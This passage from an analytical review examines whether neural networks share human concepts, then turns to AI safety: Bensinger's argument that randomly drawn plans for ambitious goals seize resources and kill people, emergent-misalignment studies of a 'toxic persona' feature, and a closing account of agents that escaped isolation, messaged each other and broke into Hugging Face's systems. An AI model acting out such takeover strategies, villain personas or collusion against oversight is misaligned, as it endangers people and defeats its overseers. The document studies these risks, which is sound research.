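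For the other subjects, Usama and Chang propose a mechanism based on attention, the step in which a transformer weights how much each earlier word contributes to the current one. On hard problems, the six models they examined spread their attention more evenly. They suggest that averaging over all the words produces a representation that depends mostly on the text and little on the model's own method, so different models end up with similar representations. The evidence is a moderate correlation, between 0.41 and 0.48 in absolute value, and they did not change the attention to see whether the similarity changed too.

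These CKA scores come from a few hundred problems, while the representations of such models typically have thousands of dimensions. Two unrelated tables of evenly spread random numbers with 3,000 columns would score about 0.94 on 201 problems and 0.93 on 224, which is higher than either score the researchers measured. Real activations have a lower chance level, but the published scores aren't enough to work out how much lower. The gap between the two scores could come from a difference in how widely the activations spread on hard and easy problems, but the difference in the number of problems is too small to produce it.

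A neighbour-based measure gives firmer evidence that models are somewhat more alike on problems they fail. It was 0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones, with a chance level of only a few per cent. The difference is therefore probably real for this set of problems, though it comes mainly from two of the four subjects.

All these scores are harder to interpret because untrained models scored higher than trained ones, both on shared neighbours (0.592 against 0.435) and on CKA. Usama and Chang infer that models start out similar and training drives them apart, and that much of the remaining similarity comes from the transformer design. This need not contradict Dravid and colleagues, who found far more matching neurons in trained networks than in untrained ones. Random networks with similar designs can place texts that share words near each other, and so have similar neighbours, even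 if no individual units respond to the same feature. A high similarity score between two trained models may therefore have little to do with what they learned.

### What agreement among networks implies about people

Even if later work settles all these disputes in favour of the Platonic hypothesis, and networks converge with one another at every scale, their representations might still differ from people's. Most of the networks in these studies are transformers, and they learn from overlapping collections of text and pictures from the internet. Something in their design or training that people lack might lead all of them to place a white cup closer to a white hat than people would.

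Agreement between networks also wouldn't show what their representations are about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the claim that different networks share a structure of meanings, but calls the further claim that they converge to an underlying reality unmotivated. One of its objections is that Huh and colleagues describe this reality as a probability distribution over events, and representations can't converge to a distribution because it isn't a representation. Huh and colleagues can answer that they mean a representation of that distribution, and their argument about pointwise mutual information describes one. Landau and Keren's objection that correlations cannot settle what a state represents is more serious.

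Agreement between vision and language models is somewhat more relevant to human concepts than agreement between two language models. Vision and language models learn from different material, so whatever they share has to be present in both photographs and text. On current evidence, they mostly share broad groupings, such as cars with cars and dogs with dogs. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so they very probably make these groupings too. Agreement among networks suggests at most that the networks share something with people, and only tests on people can establish how much. The comparison also covers only things that someone has photographed and captioned, so it provides little evidence about concepts such as ownership or promises, which have no characteristic appearance but matter in many plans.

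## How far networks share human concepts

Researchers often use the odd-one-out task to compare networks with people. A person sees three pictures, such as a cup, a bowl and a shoe, and picks the one least like the other two. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes THINGS, a widely used dataset in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million such choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. For a vision network, researchers calculate how similar its activations are for each pair of pictures and treat the picture left out of the most similar pair as the network's choice. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

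People disagree about many of these triplets, so no model can match every answer. The best possible score, called the noise ceiling, is about 66.7 per cent for THINGS. A model that scores 50 per cent is therefore halfway between guessing and the ceiling. Bosch and colleagues point out that networks rarely reach the ceiling when compared with brains and behaviour, so the networks must miss something that people share.

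Some researchers instead use the rate at which people agree with one another, which a model can exceed. Suppose 60 per cent of people pick the shoe, 20 per cent the cup and 20 per cent the bowl. Two people chosen at random agree 44 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). A model that always picks the shoe agrees with a random person 60 per cent of the time and with the majority every time. It predicts the typical answer well, but this doesn't make its concepts more human than a person's.

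### Perception

Most classically trained vision networks rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on overall shape, as Bosch and colleagues also note. Someone who sees a cup with the surface of a sponge will still call it a cup, but such a network may well call it a sponge. The network may still represent the shape. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) found in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* that an image classifier was sensitive to round, boxy and tube-like shapes. The texture bias may therefore come partly from how networks use their features.

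Networks and people also ignore different details in images. VGG-16, the classifier in that study, reduces a photograph of about 150,000 numbers to 4,096 activations in the layer before its output, so many different images must produce the same activations there. People also see some different images as identical, but often not the same ones as the network. Researchers can adjust random noise until a network's late activations match those for a photograph of a cup, and people often still see only noise in the resulting image.

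### Object dimensions that many networks share

Mahner's 2026 comparison of 162 vision models measured which aspects of object similarity recur from model to model, and whether those aspects matter to brains and people. The study scored this "universality" in five steps:

1. Run 22,248 pictures (12 of each THINGS object) through a model and record the activations in the layer before the output.
2. Convert the distance d between each pair of pictures into a similarity, exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
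3. Give each picture 50 numbers, none of them negative, so that multiplying two pictures' numbers position by position and adding the products comes close to their similarity. Each position is a dimension, and one might be high for all pictures of food.
4. Pair each dimension in one model with one in another model so that total agreement is as high as possible. Agreement between dimensions w and v is their squared cosine, (w · v)² / (‖w‖² ‖v‖²).
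5. Average a dimension's agreement over the other 161 models, and correct for chance by shuffling the pictures.

If a dimension has the values 1, 1 and 0 for a cup, a bowl and a shoe, and the matching dimension in another model has the values 1, 0 and 0, their agreement is 0.5 before the correction.

Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the procedure on a single model gave a median of only 0.84, so the best dimensions reached about two thirds of the practical maximum. Volunteers looked at the pictures with the highest values on 1,059 of the dimensions. They could find no common theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. About 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions grouped pictures by type of object or by idea, sometimes combined with similar appearance.

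Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74 across models). This area is a late stage of visual processing, where many neurons respond to whole objects. These models were also better at predicting people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions matched 42 per cent of human choices, and the other half matched 37 per cent.

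This supports Cannell's view that brains and networks converge for a common reason, and the convergence extends well beyond stripe detectors. But 42 per cent is only about a quarter of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling. The less universal dimensions also contributed as much as the universal ones to the models' own similarity structure, so much of how a network arranges objects depends on dimensions that few other networks share and that people often cannot interpret.

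The same study tested which inductive biases make a model's dimensions more universal.

| What differed | Models compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 classifiers of four types | None detected |
| Number of parameters | All 162 | None detected |
| Accuracy at naming photographs | 101 | None detected |
| Size of the training set | 6 with the smaller set, 6 with the larger | None detected |
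| Training task | 23 networks of one design | Highest for recognising objects and scenes, lowest for simple two-dimensional image tasks |
| Kind of training image | 4 networks of one design | Lowest for faces alone, highest for varied objects |

The study concludes that no single bias accounts for universality, but some of its comparisons were too small to rule out an effect. One covered only nine models with three training objectives, and the estimated effect was large but not statistically significant. The models also come from a field that mostly builds systems for tasks people find useful. Training on object recognition produced more universal dimensions, so some of the convergence may reflect the tasks people choose.

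### A common arrangement among people

Comparing networks with people makes sense only if people's representations are alike. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, tested this with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Eight people had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times. For each person, the researchers trained an encoder to turn brain responses to repeated viewings of the same photograph into similar vectors.

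They then rotated one person's vectors to fit another's, without using any photograph that both had seen. Their program divided each person's vectors into clusters, matched each cluster to one of the other person's that had similar relations to the clusters around it, and used the matches to find and refine a rotation. Someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same towns in much the same way.

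The test used 515 other photographs that all eight people had seen. After rotation, the nearest vector in the second person's data belonged to the correct photograph 78 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. Training on matched photographs raised this only to about 88 per cent. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.63, so the arrangements were similar but not identical.

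The study borrows the word "Platonic" from work on networks but mainly compares brains with brains. When the researchers described the brain responses using features from existing vision or language models, matching between people fell to 35–48 per cent, even though the distances agreed slightly better than before. The networks' features apparently preserved broad relations between photographs but lost some of what distinguishes one from another. The researchers' own encoder also had an advantage because they had trained it specifically to recognise repeated photographs.

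### The same choice for different reasons

Mahner and colleagues looked for the reasons behind odd-one-out choices. They generated 20 million choices from VGG-16's activations and gave each object a list of non-negative numbers that predicted the choices. They did the same for the 4.7 million human choices. In this kind of model, the probability that two objects go together is

P(cup, bowl) = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)],

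where s₁ is the similarity of the cup and the bowl, and s₂ and s₃ are the similarities of the other two pairs. Suppose the cup and the bowl both have a 2 on a "tableware" dimension, the shoe has a 0, and nothing else matters. Then s₁ is 4, the others are 0, and the probability is 96 per cent. Without that dimension it falls to 33 per cent. By removing one dimension at a time, the researchers could find out which one mattered most to each choice.

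The procedure gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The lists are sparse because the method forces them to be, as a sparse autoencoder does. The overall similarity between people and the network was moderate (a correlation of 0.55), though the best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80.

Raters judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, but they judged many more of the network's dimensions to be about appearance or a mixture of the two. Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in content. One human dimension was high for animals, but its counterpart in the network was low for some animals and high for cages and mesh.

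The network often made the same choice as people but based it on different dimensions. For example, a person might pair a white cup with a white bowl because both are tableware, while a network might pair them because both are white and round. This would count as agreement in the score, but asking each to match the cup with either a black bowl or a white shoe could reveal the difference. dxu's question calls for this kind of test.

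VGG-16, an old network trained only on labelled photographs, relied more on appearance than on meaning. CLIP, which was trained with captions, still relied more on appearance, but less strongly than VGG-16.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models, some of which could also process pictures. The choices yielded 66 dimensions that people could interpret and that grouped objects in ways similar to how people group them. The dimensions also corresponded well to activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) reports that the models that could process pictures matched human choices better than the others.

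Du and colleagues describe the models' object representations as fundamentally similar, but not identical, to human ones. This fits Cannell's view of language models as distillations of human brains. The match with brain areas is less specific than it sounds, because a model that did little more than separate faces, bodies and places would predict some of the activity in areas that specialise in them.

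### Categories and their typical members

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models reflect such differences. They used data from psychology experiments of the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture, fruit and birds. For more than 40 models, they clustered the items by each model's activations and compared the clusters with the human categories.

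The average agreement was about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Models did much worse on typicality. One example of the test is whether the vector for "bird" was closer to the vector for "robin" than to the vector for "penguin". In most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best were also worse at typicality than the input layer.

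Shani and colleagues argue that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They scored each set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category),

where I(X; C) is the information that an item's category gives about which item it is, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A low score means simple categories whose members lie close together. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But the researchers made those clusters with k-means, a procedure that tries to minimise exactly the distance in the second term, and they measured the distances in the model's own activations. Human categories start at a disadvantage on such a test, so it is weak evidence that models and people organise concepts on different principles.

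The typicality result is stronger, though it also depends on the method. The distance between two word vectors may not capture everything a model represents about robins, and a model might give sensible typicality ratings if asked directly. Shani and colleagues needed access to activations, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Among the models they tested, newer and larger ones had not closed the gap. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, reached 0.38 on typicality, and its best score on categories was 0.60.

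### Training on human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried to make vision networks more human-like. They fitted a linear transformation of the activations of SigLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, to the THINGS choices. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent. They then used the adjusted network to label ten million triplets of other photographs, and trained several vision networks to reproduce those labels.

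To test the results, researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three types of picture triplet. The pictures came from three different categories, from a single category, or two from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a network scored a match if it chose the same picture as most of them.

| Triplet | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
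|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| One category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

Before this training, most networks separated categories well but represented the relations between them poorly. One classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruit because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, it placed lizards closer to other animals. For triplets from three categories, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and how long people took to answer also rose, from below 0.2 to about 0.5.

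Some networks already contained most of the relevant information. A linear transformation alone raised the score of a smaller version of SigLIP from 47 to 68 per cent on triplets from three categories, about as much as full training did. That network evidently represented distinctions that matter to people but weighted them wrongly. A large classifier trained only on labelled photographs rose from 35 to just 42 per cent with a linear transformation and needed full training to reach 69 per cent.

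This result partly supports each side of the dispute between Cannell and dxu. The gap was small enough for a modest set of human judgements to close much of it, but ordinary training on photographs had not closed it. Before the extra training, the largest classifier was less human-like than the smallest, which fits poorly with the idea that greater capacity makes networks more human-like.

The new arrangement also made most of the networks better at recognising a category from a single example (32 of 40 comparisons improved), and made all of them more accurate on a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

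The more recent multimodal models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision networks before those networks received extra training, and clearly worse than the networks after it. Learning from text as well as pictures seems to reduce the bias towards appearance, but it did not by itself produce human-like relations between distant categories. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

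### Abstract words

Pictures can't show whether a network represents abstract concepts as people do, so researchers use words. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words, covering emotion, salience, mental imagery, the senses and movement. Both models agreed strongly with people on dimensions that don't involve the senses or movement, and less well on those that do. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the study links to GPT-4's additional training on pictures. The improvement extended to touch, even though pictures provide no direct experience of it.

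The Umwelt hypothesis predicts this pattern. A newer model was again closer to people. But a model trained on many descriptions of grief might rate the word the same way people do and still draw different inferences about what a grieving person would do.

*Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that language models organise concepts in ways strikingly similar to WikiData, a public database of facts and the relations between them. The comparison tests relations that word ratings leave out, such as a cup being a kind of container. But WikiData records what its editors agreed to write down, which may differ from how people think.

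*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics of neural networks have pointed to weaknesses in causal reasoning, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology (working out what others think and want). Tests of these abilities bear more directly on shared concepts than similarity judgements do, because someone can judge a cup and a bowl to be similar without knowing which will fall off a tilted tray.

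### Concepts that people had to learn

All these comparisons start from human concepts and check whether networks have them, so they can't reveal concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and leaves out anything irrelevant, and they assumed that the network represents each concept as a direction in activation space.

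The method first searches for directions associated with a particular plan, using both AlphaZero's network and the moves AlphaZero considers ahead. It uses the same kind of penalty as sparse coding to keep each direction simple. It then keeps only concepts that contain something found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and that are teachable, meaning that another program can learn them and use them to do better at a task.

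The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the king's side with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to start moving its pieces to the other side of the board. After studying examples of AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose.

This is good evidence that a system can have useful knowledge that the best human experts lack, and that people can learn at least some of it. Many of the concepts combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles, so they were not wholly foreign. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players, unlike AlphaZero, have fixed habits about which ideas suit which positions. Earlier research had also found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, even though it never saw a human game. Cannell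 could fairly cite this as evidence that networks can converge on human concepts without imitating people.

The study doesn't show that people could learn every concept AlphaZero has. The filters removed concepts that another program couldn't learn, and the search would miss any that the network doesn't represent as a single direction. The method might therefore leave out exactly the concepts that deserve to be called alien. A grandmaster who chooses the same moves as AlphaZero also may not have the same concept, since a simpler rule of thumb may pick the same moves in the positions tested.

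Chess is also an unusually favourable case. The rules are fixed, players can check an idea by playing it out, and the pupils were among the best players in the world. An unfamiliar concept in biology or finance might be much harder to notice and teach. Even a learnable concept can surprise people until someone identifies and explains it.

### Agreement by level

The evidence supports different verdicts for different kinds of concept.

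| Level | Agreement with people | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, colour and texture | Partial | Networks weigh these differently and ignore different changes to an image |
| Broad object categories | Strong | The same grouping can rest on different properties |
| Relations between distant categories | Weak in many vision networks, strong after training on human judgements | Most tests use photographs of single objects |
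| Typicality within a category | Weak in the language models tested | Distances between word vectors may understate what a model represents |
| Abstract words | Strong outside the senses and movement | Ratings do not test inference |
| Expert concepts learned without human examples | Some overlap, with some concepts new to people | The evidence comes from one game |
| Harm, consent and similar concepts | Not established by these studies | Neither object pictures nor word ratings test them properly |

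The last row matters most for AI safety. THINGS and the category experiments cover concepts like furniture and birds, and a photograph rarely shows whether someone has consented. The word ratings in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* come closest to covering concepts like consent, because they include emotion. But two people can find the word "harm" equally unpleasant and still disagree about whether a surgeon harms a patient by cutting off an infected toe.

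A proper test of whether a model shares the human concept of consent would use cases where some of the usual signs of consent are present and others are missing. A patient might sign a form without reading it, agree under threat, or say yes and then change their mind. Researchers could compare the model's judgements with people's, then change its representation of consent and check whether its proposed actions change too. Familiar cases would reveal little, because a language model has probably read the usual answers. People also disagree about some of the hard cases, so researchers would first have to measure the noise ceiling, the highest agreement a model could reach given that disagreement, which might differ between communities.

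## What shared concepts would change about sampled plans

Suppose such tests showed that a model shares people's concepts of harm and consent. Whether that made its plans safer would depend on how the model comes up with plans and chooses between them. The 2023 dispute began with an argument about this.

### The argument about random plans

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger imagines drawing a plan, or sequence of actions, at random from "the space of all writable plans (weighted by length, in any extant formal language)". We know only that carrying out the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability. His example is fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed). Bensinger claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

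A plan can be dangerous without any malice. A goal this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could also do great damage. For almost any goal, a plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats. AI safety researchers call such steps convergent instrumental strategies. Human bodies and the food, water and air they need are resources, and living people are potential threats because they could build a rival AI. Bensinger says that the vast majority of successful plans, though not all, are lethal.

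The argument so far is about plans in general. Bensinger applies it to AI by claiming that future systems' plans will resemble these random draws more than they resemble human plans. He attributes the difference to complicated machinery in the human brain, which developers would not reproduce just by raising an AI like a child.

If L is a plan's length in bits, the usual way to favour short plans is to give each one a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, as Solomonoff induction does with programs. The claim about random plans is then that this fraction is close to 1:

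P(lethal | success) = (total weight of lethal plans that succeed) / (total weight of all plans that succeed).

### Objections to the random draw

Pope objected that training is nothing like picking at random from all the weight settings that give a network a low error. Other commenters replied that a random pick can still be biased towards simple solutions. One cited experiments in which researchers kept giving a network new random weights until its error happened to be low. The solutions found this way had much the same biases as those found by training.

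Pope answered that any process that produces plans, including the human brain, can be described as sampling from some distribution. We therefore can't judge the danger from the fact that plans are sampled until someone says which distribution a trained network samples from and how it differs from a person's. He is right that Bensinger's post doesn't specify this. He also pointed out that human plans don't look like random draws, even though evolution and learning are search processes. The human example is weaker evidence, because all humans come from the same evolutionary search, and a different search might have turned out differently.

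Another commenter doubted the claim about random plans itself. Bensinger's reasons suggest that seizing resources makes a plan more likely to succeed, but they don't establish that lethal plans have most of the weight among successful ones. Taking over the world may require more instructions than a gentler plan with the same goal.

Suppose the gentle plan needs 1,000 bits of instructions and the takeover plan needs 1,020. The takeover plan then has 2⁻²⁰ of the gentle plan's weight, or about a millionth. Having many variants does not increase its total weight, because adding k bits that make no difference to the outcome creates 2ᵏ versions, each with 2⁻ᵏ of the original weight. Greater reliability would not help much either. If the takeover plan works 99 per cent of the time and the gentle plan 1 per cent, this makes up only a factor of 99 out of a million. But if the takeover plan is instead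 20 bits shorter than the gentle one, it is about a million times as likely.

Nobody has measured these lengths, so the claim that lethal plans dominate is a guess. Bensinger could reply that the shortest plan for a superhuman goal is probably to build a very capable system and let it work out the details. That may be true, but whether the plan is lethal would then depend on what that system does, which is what we were supposed to learn from the random draw.

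### A narrower version

A participant who largely agreed with dxu suggested that Bensinger restate the argument to say that people draw their plans from a distribution shaped by human biology and culture. In this version, large networks lack these influences, so their plans will differ from human plans much more than any two people's plans differ from each other. The participant hoped that training on human data would narrow the gap but wanted to see a careful argument for this.

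This version is better because researchers could test it by comparing the plans people and AI systems propose. But a difference between those plans is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose a café needs clean cups by noon, and people propose washing up 80 per cent of the time, buying cups 15 per cent and taking the neighbouring café's cups 5 per cent.

| Plan | People | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
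| Wash up | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| Buy cups | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Take the neighbour's cups | 5% | 25% | 0% |

Both systems differ from people by 20 percentage points, meaning that 20 points would have to move between plans to make either system's column match the one for people. But only system A steals more than people do. The restated argument therefore still depends on convergent instrumental strategies to explain why AI plans would differ in a harmful direction. Bensinger's reasons for expecting this are strongest for very ambitious goals. Someone can get clean cups without controlling many resources, but may not be able to build a whole-brain emulation that way.

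### Four parts of planning

It is easier to see where concepts matter if we divide planning into four parts.

| Part | What it does | Example in the café |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what each plan would lead to | Washing up gives 30 clean cups by noon, and theft gives 60 |
| Proposal distribution | Determines how often each plan comes up | Washing up comes up often, theft rarely |
| Criterion | Gives each plan a score | The number of clean cups at noon |
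| Strength of selection | Determines how strongly high scores affect the choice | Take the first plan, or the best of a thousand |

Real systems may not have four separate parts. A language model that writes a single plan does not visibly compare it with others, but if its developers trained it on rewards, they have already selected for the kinds of plans that scored well.

Shared concepts would mostly affect a system's world model and its proposal distribution. A system without the concept of ownership might not predict that the neighbour will object to losing her cups. A system that groups situations as people do, and has learned from their plans, will also tend to propose the same options they would. But its concepts don't determine what criterion it uses to select plans or how strongly it selects.

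Cannell's own example illustrates this, since its two agents have the same model of the world and still end up killing each other. He had AIXI agents in mind, which all use Solomonoff induction and differ only in their rewards.

In the milder café case, two systems understand theft equally well, and both predict that washing up would provide 30 cups and take none from the neighbour, while theft would provide 60 cups and leave her with 60 fewer. One system counts only its own cups, so it scores theft at 60 and washing up at 30, and steals. The other subtracts the neighbour's loss, so it scores theft at 0 and washing up at 30, and washes up.

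Shared concepts can even help cause a conflict. If each café is run by a system that counts only its own cups, each system will recognise the other café's cupboard as a good place to find more.

Cannell argues, more hopefully, that LLMs can learn value judgements from human text, which implies that training on text would supply some of the criterion too. That is plausible, but it is a separate claim from the one about shared concepts. Later training on rewards could change a model's goals without changing its concepts.

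### How selection changes the odds

Suppose 1 per cent of the plans a system proposes are harmful, and harmful plans always score higher than harmless ones. The system samples n plans independently and carries out the one with the highest score. It picks a harmless plan only if all n are harmless, so

P(harmful) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is 1 per cent with one sample, 9.6 per cent with 10, 63 per cent with 100 and over 99.9 per cent with 1,000. The proposals are equally good in every case.

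Making the proposals more human-like might reduce the share of harmful ones. If that share fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a harmful choice with 100 samples would fall from 63 to 9.5 per cent. But with 1,000 samples, the chance would be 63 per cent again. Under these assumptions, considering ten times as many plans cancels out a tenfold reduction in the share of harmful ones.

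These results depend heavily on the assumption that harmful plans always score best. In the next table, the share of harmful plans stays at 1 per cent, and only their scores relative to other plans change.

| Scores of harmful plans | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always higher | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Somewhat higher on average | 1% | 3% | 8% | 15% |
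| No different | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Always lower | 1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

In the second row, the scores of both kinds of plan follow bell curves with the same spread, and the average harmful plan scores one standard deviation higher than the average harmless one. Stronger selection still increases the danger, but much more slowly. If harm and score are unrelated, selection makes no difference. If harmful plans always score worst, the system picks one only when every sample is harmful, so considering more plans makes it safer.

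When selection is strong, the criterion therefore matters more than the proposals. Counting only clean cups puts theft in the top row, but subtracting a large enough penalty for the neighbour's loss moves it to the bottom.

The commenter who doubted that lethal plans dominate also suspected that Bensinger was tacitly assuming an AI that maximises its chance of success. A system could instead take the first plan that seems good enough. If a is the share of harmful plans that pass this test and b is the share of harmless plans that pass, then

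P(harmful) = 0.01a / (0.01a + 0.99b).

For an easy task, all the harmful plans and half the harmless ones might pass, which gives a 2 per cent chance of harm, however long the system searches. For a harder task, if all the harmful plans still passed but only 1 per cent of the harmless ones did, the chance would be 50 per cent. Settling for a good enough plan is no protection if the task is so ambitious that harmless plans rarely achieve it. But harmful plans get harder to carry out too, and if both shares fall by the same factor, the chance of harm does not change. Bensinger's argument requires the share of harmless plans that pass to fall much faster than the share of harmful ones, and his general reasons for expecting this do not show how much faster it would fall.

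### What shared concepts would help with

In 2023 Bensinger complained that developers could mostly shape only outward behaviour, and that nobody knew how to look inside a system designing nanotechnology and verify that it was working towards the intended goal. Shared concepts would probably make both problems more manageable by making it easier for people to influence and check the system's plans, although they do not determine what the system aims for.

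**Stating goals.** A café owner could tell the system to get clean cups but not to take anyone's cups without their consent. This works only if the system's concept of consent matches hers. Suppose the system counts any signed form as consent. Among a thousand plans, the best-scoring one might be to have the neighbour sign away her cups on a form she hasn't read. The system's concept could match the owner's in every ordinary case and still fail here, because strong selection favours plans that exploit small differences in meaning.

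People can judge a plan better if its steps correspond to things they understand. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could learn some unfamiliar ideas, but they worked from selected examples and had time to think. A person who has to approve hundreds of plans an hour may miss a harmful step, even one written in plain English.

**Detecting bad plans.** If a network represents theft in a form that researchers can find, they can build a detector and reject plans that activate it. In the earlier case, harmful plans make up 1 per cent of proposals and always score best. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them leaves a 0.1 per cent chance that any given sample is harmful and gets through. With 1,000 samples, the chance that the system carries out a harmful plan is still 63 per cent. A detector that catches 99.9 per cent reduces it to about 1 per cent.

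This assumes that the detector misses plans at random. It might instead miss only one kind, such as thefts that look like borrowing, and a system that learns from rejected plans may come to propose more of that kind. The numbers also leave out false alarms, which would make people less willing to use a strict detector. Shared concepts help with oversight, but how much they help depends on how closely they match and how hard the system searches.

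### A human persona behind bad behaviour

Experiments on emergent misalignment give some evidence about how human concepts affect a model's behavior. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area, they trained a model on 6,000 questions with incorrect answers. In one example, the model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers did not behave like this.

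To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They gave the original model and the retrained ones 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour, and recorded which features became more active after retraining.
2. They took 1,000 features with large increases and added each one's direction to the original model's activations.
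3. They kept the ten features that most strongly made the model misbehave without making it incoherent.
4. They looked at the texts that activated these ten features most.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on prompts in which users try to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. Amplifying the feature made the original model give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

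Wang and colleagues think the model learned many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Training on wrong answers then strengthened the bad characters, because a character who gives harmful advice makes wrong answers more likely. Those characters have other habits too, so the model also started recommending crimes. Some reasoning models that the researchers rewarded for wrong answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

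This is better evidence of a human-like concept than a feature's label usually is. The researchers selected the features for their effect on behaviour and interpreted them only afterwards, so they did not just keep the ones they could understand. Changing the feature also affected answers on many subjects in a way that fits the idea of a villain. For example, the model recommended more illegal acts but did not get more facts wrong.

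However, a person who writes insecure code for a while does not usually go on to recommend bank robbery. The model seems to have the human concept of a villain, but it applied that concept where most people would not. So the experiments give some support to both Cannell's view that language models contain human concepts and dxu's worry that a system can use familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways. They also show that human concepts can be harmful, since human writing includes many villains.

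The result was also useful for detection. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the toxic persona became noticeably more active with only 5 per cent incorrect data, even though the models still scored zero on the usual test for misaligned answers. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. It was also easy to reverse, with just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminating the malicious answers. Some of the other bad behaviour on a wider test did not fully disappear.

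Wang and colleagues caution that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what behaviour to look for, another model could recognise it reliably, and the retraining was short and narrow. Their method might miss a problem that nobody thought to test for, especially one with no familiar name.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a later study by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), found similar features in four open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. Amplifying a single feature in one of them, Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, while retraining on bad advice had produced at most 35 per cent in any of the four. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues chose which features to test partly by their labels, so it is less surprising that the successful ones made sense to people. But the labels did carry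 information, because in the three models where they checked, the selected features produced coherent misaligned answers more often than randomly chosen ones, which almost never did.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for texts that activate these features. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power, which fits the idea that the persona comes from human writing. Training the models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did.

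A story about a villain may teach a model to describe villains, while a set of answers teaches it to reply as one. The wording typical of language models may also matter, and the study could not separate these explanations. The study also used web documents in place of the models' real training data, which their developers have not published. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn the concept of a villain from human text without acting on it, and that later training has a large influence on whether it does. This is the distinction between what a system understands and the criterion it uses.

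### Reasons people could recognise

An incident in July 2026 is a less controlled example. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are language models that can take actions on a computer, on cybersecurity tasks. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

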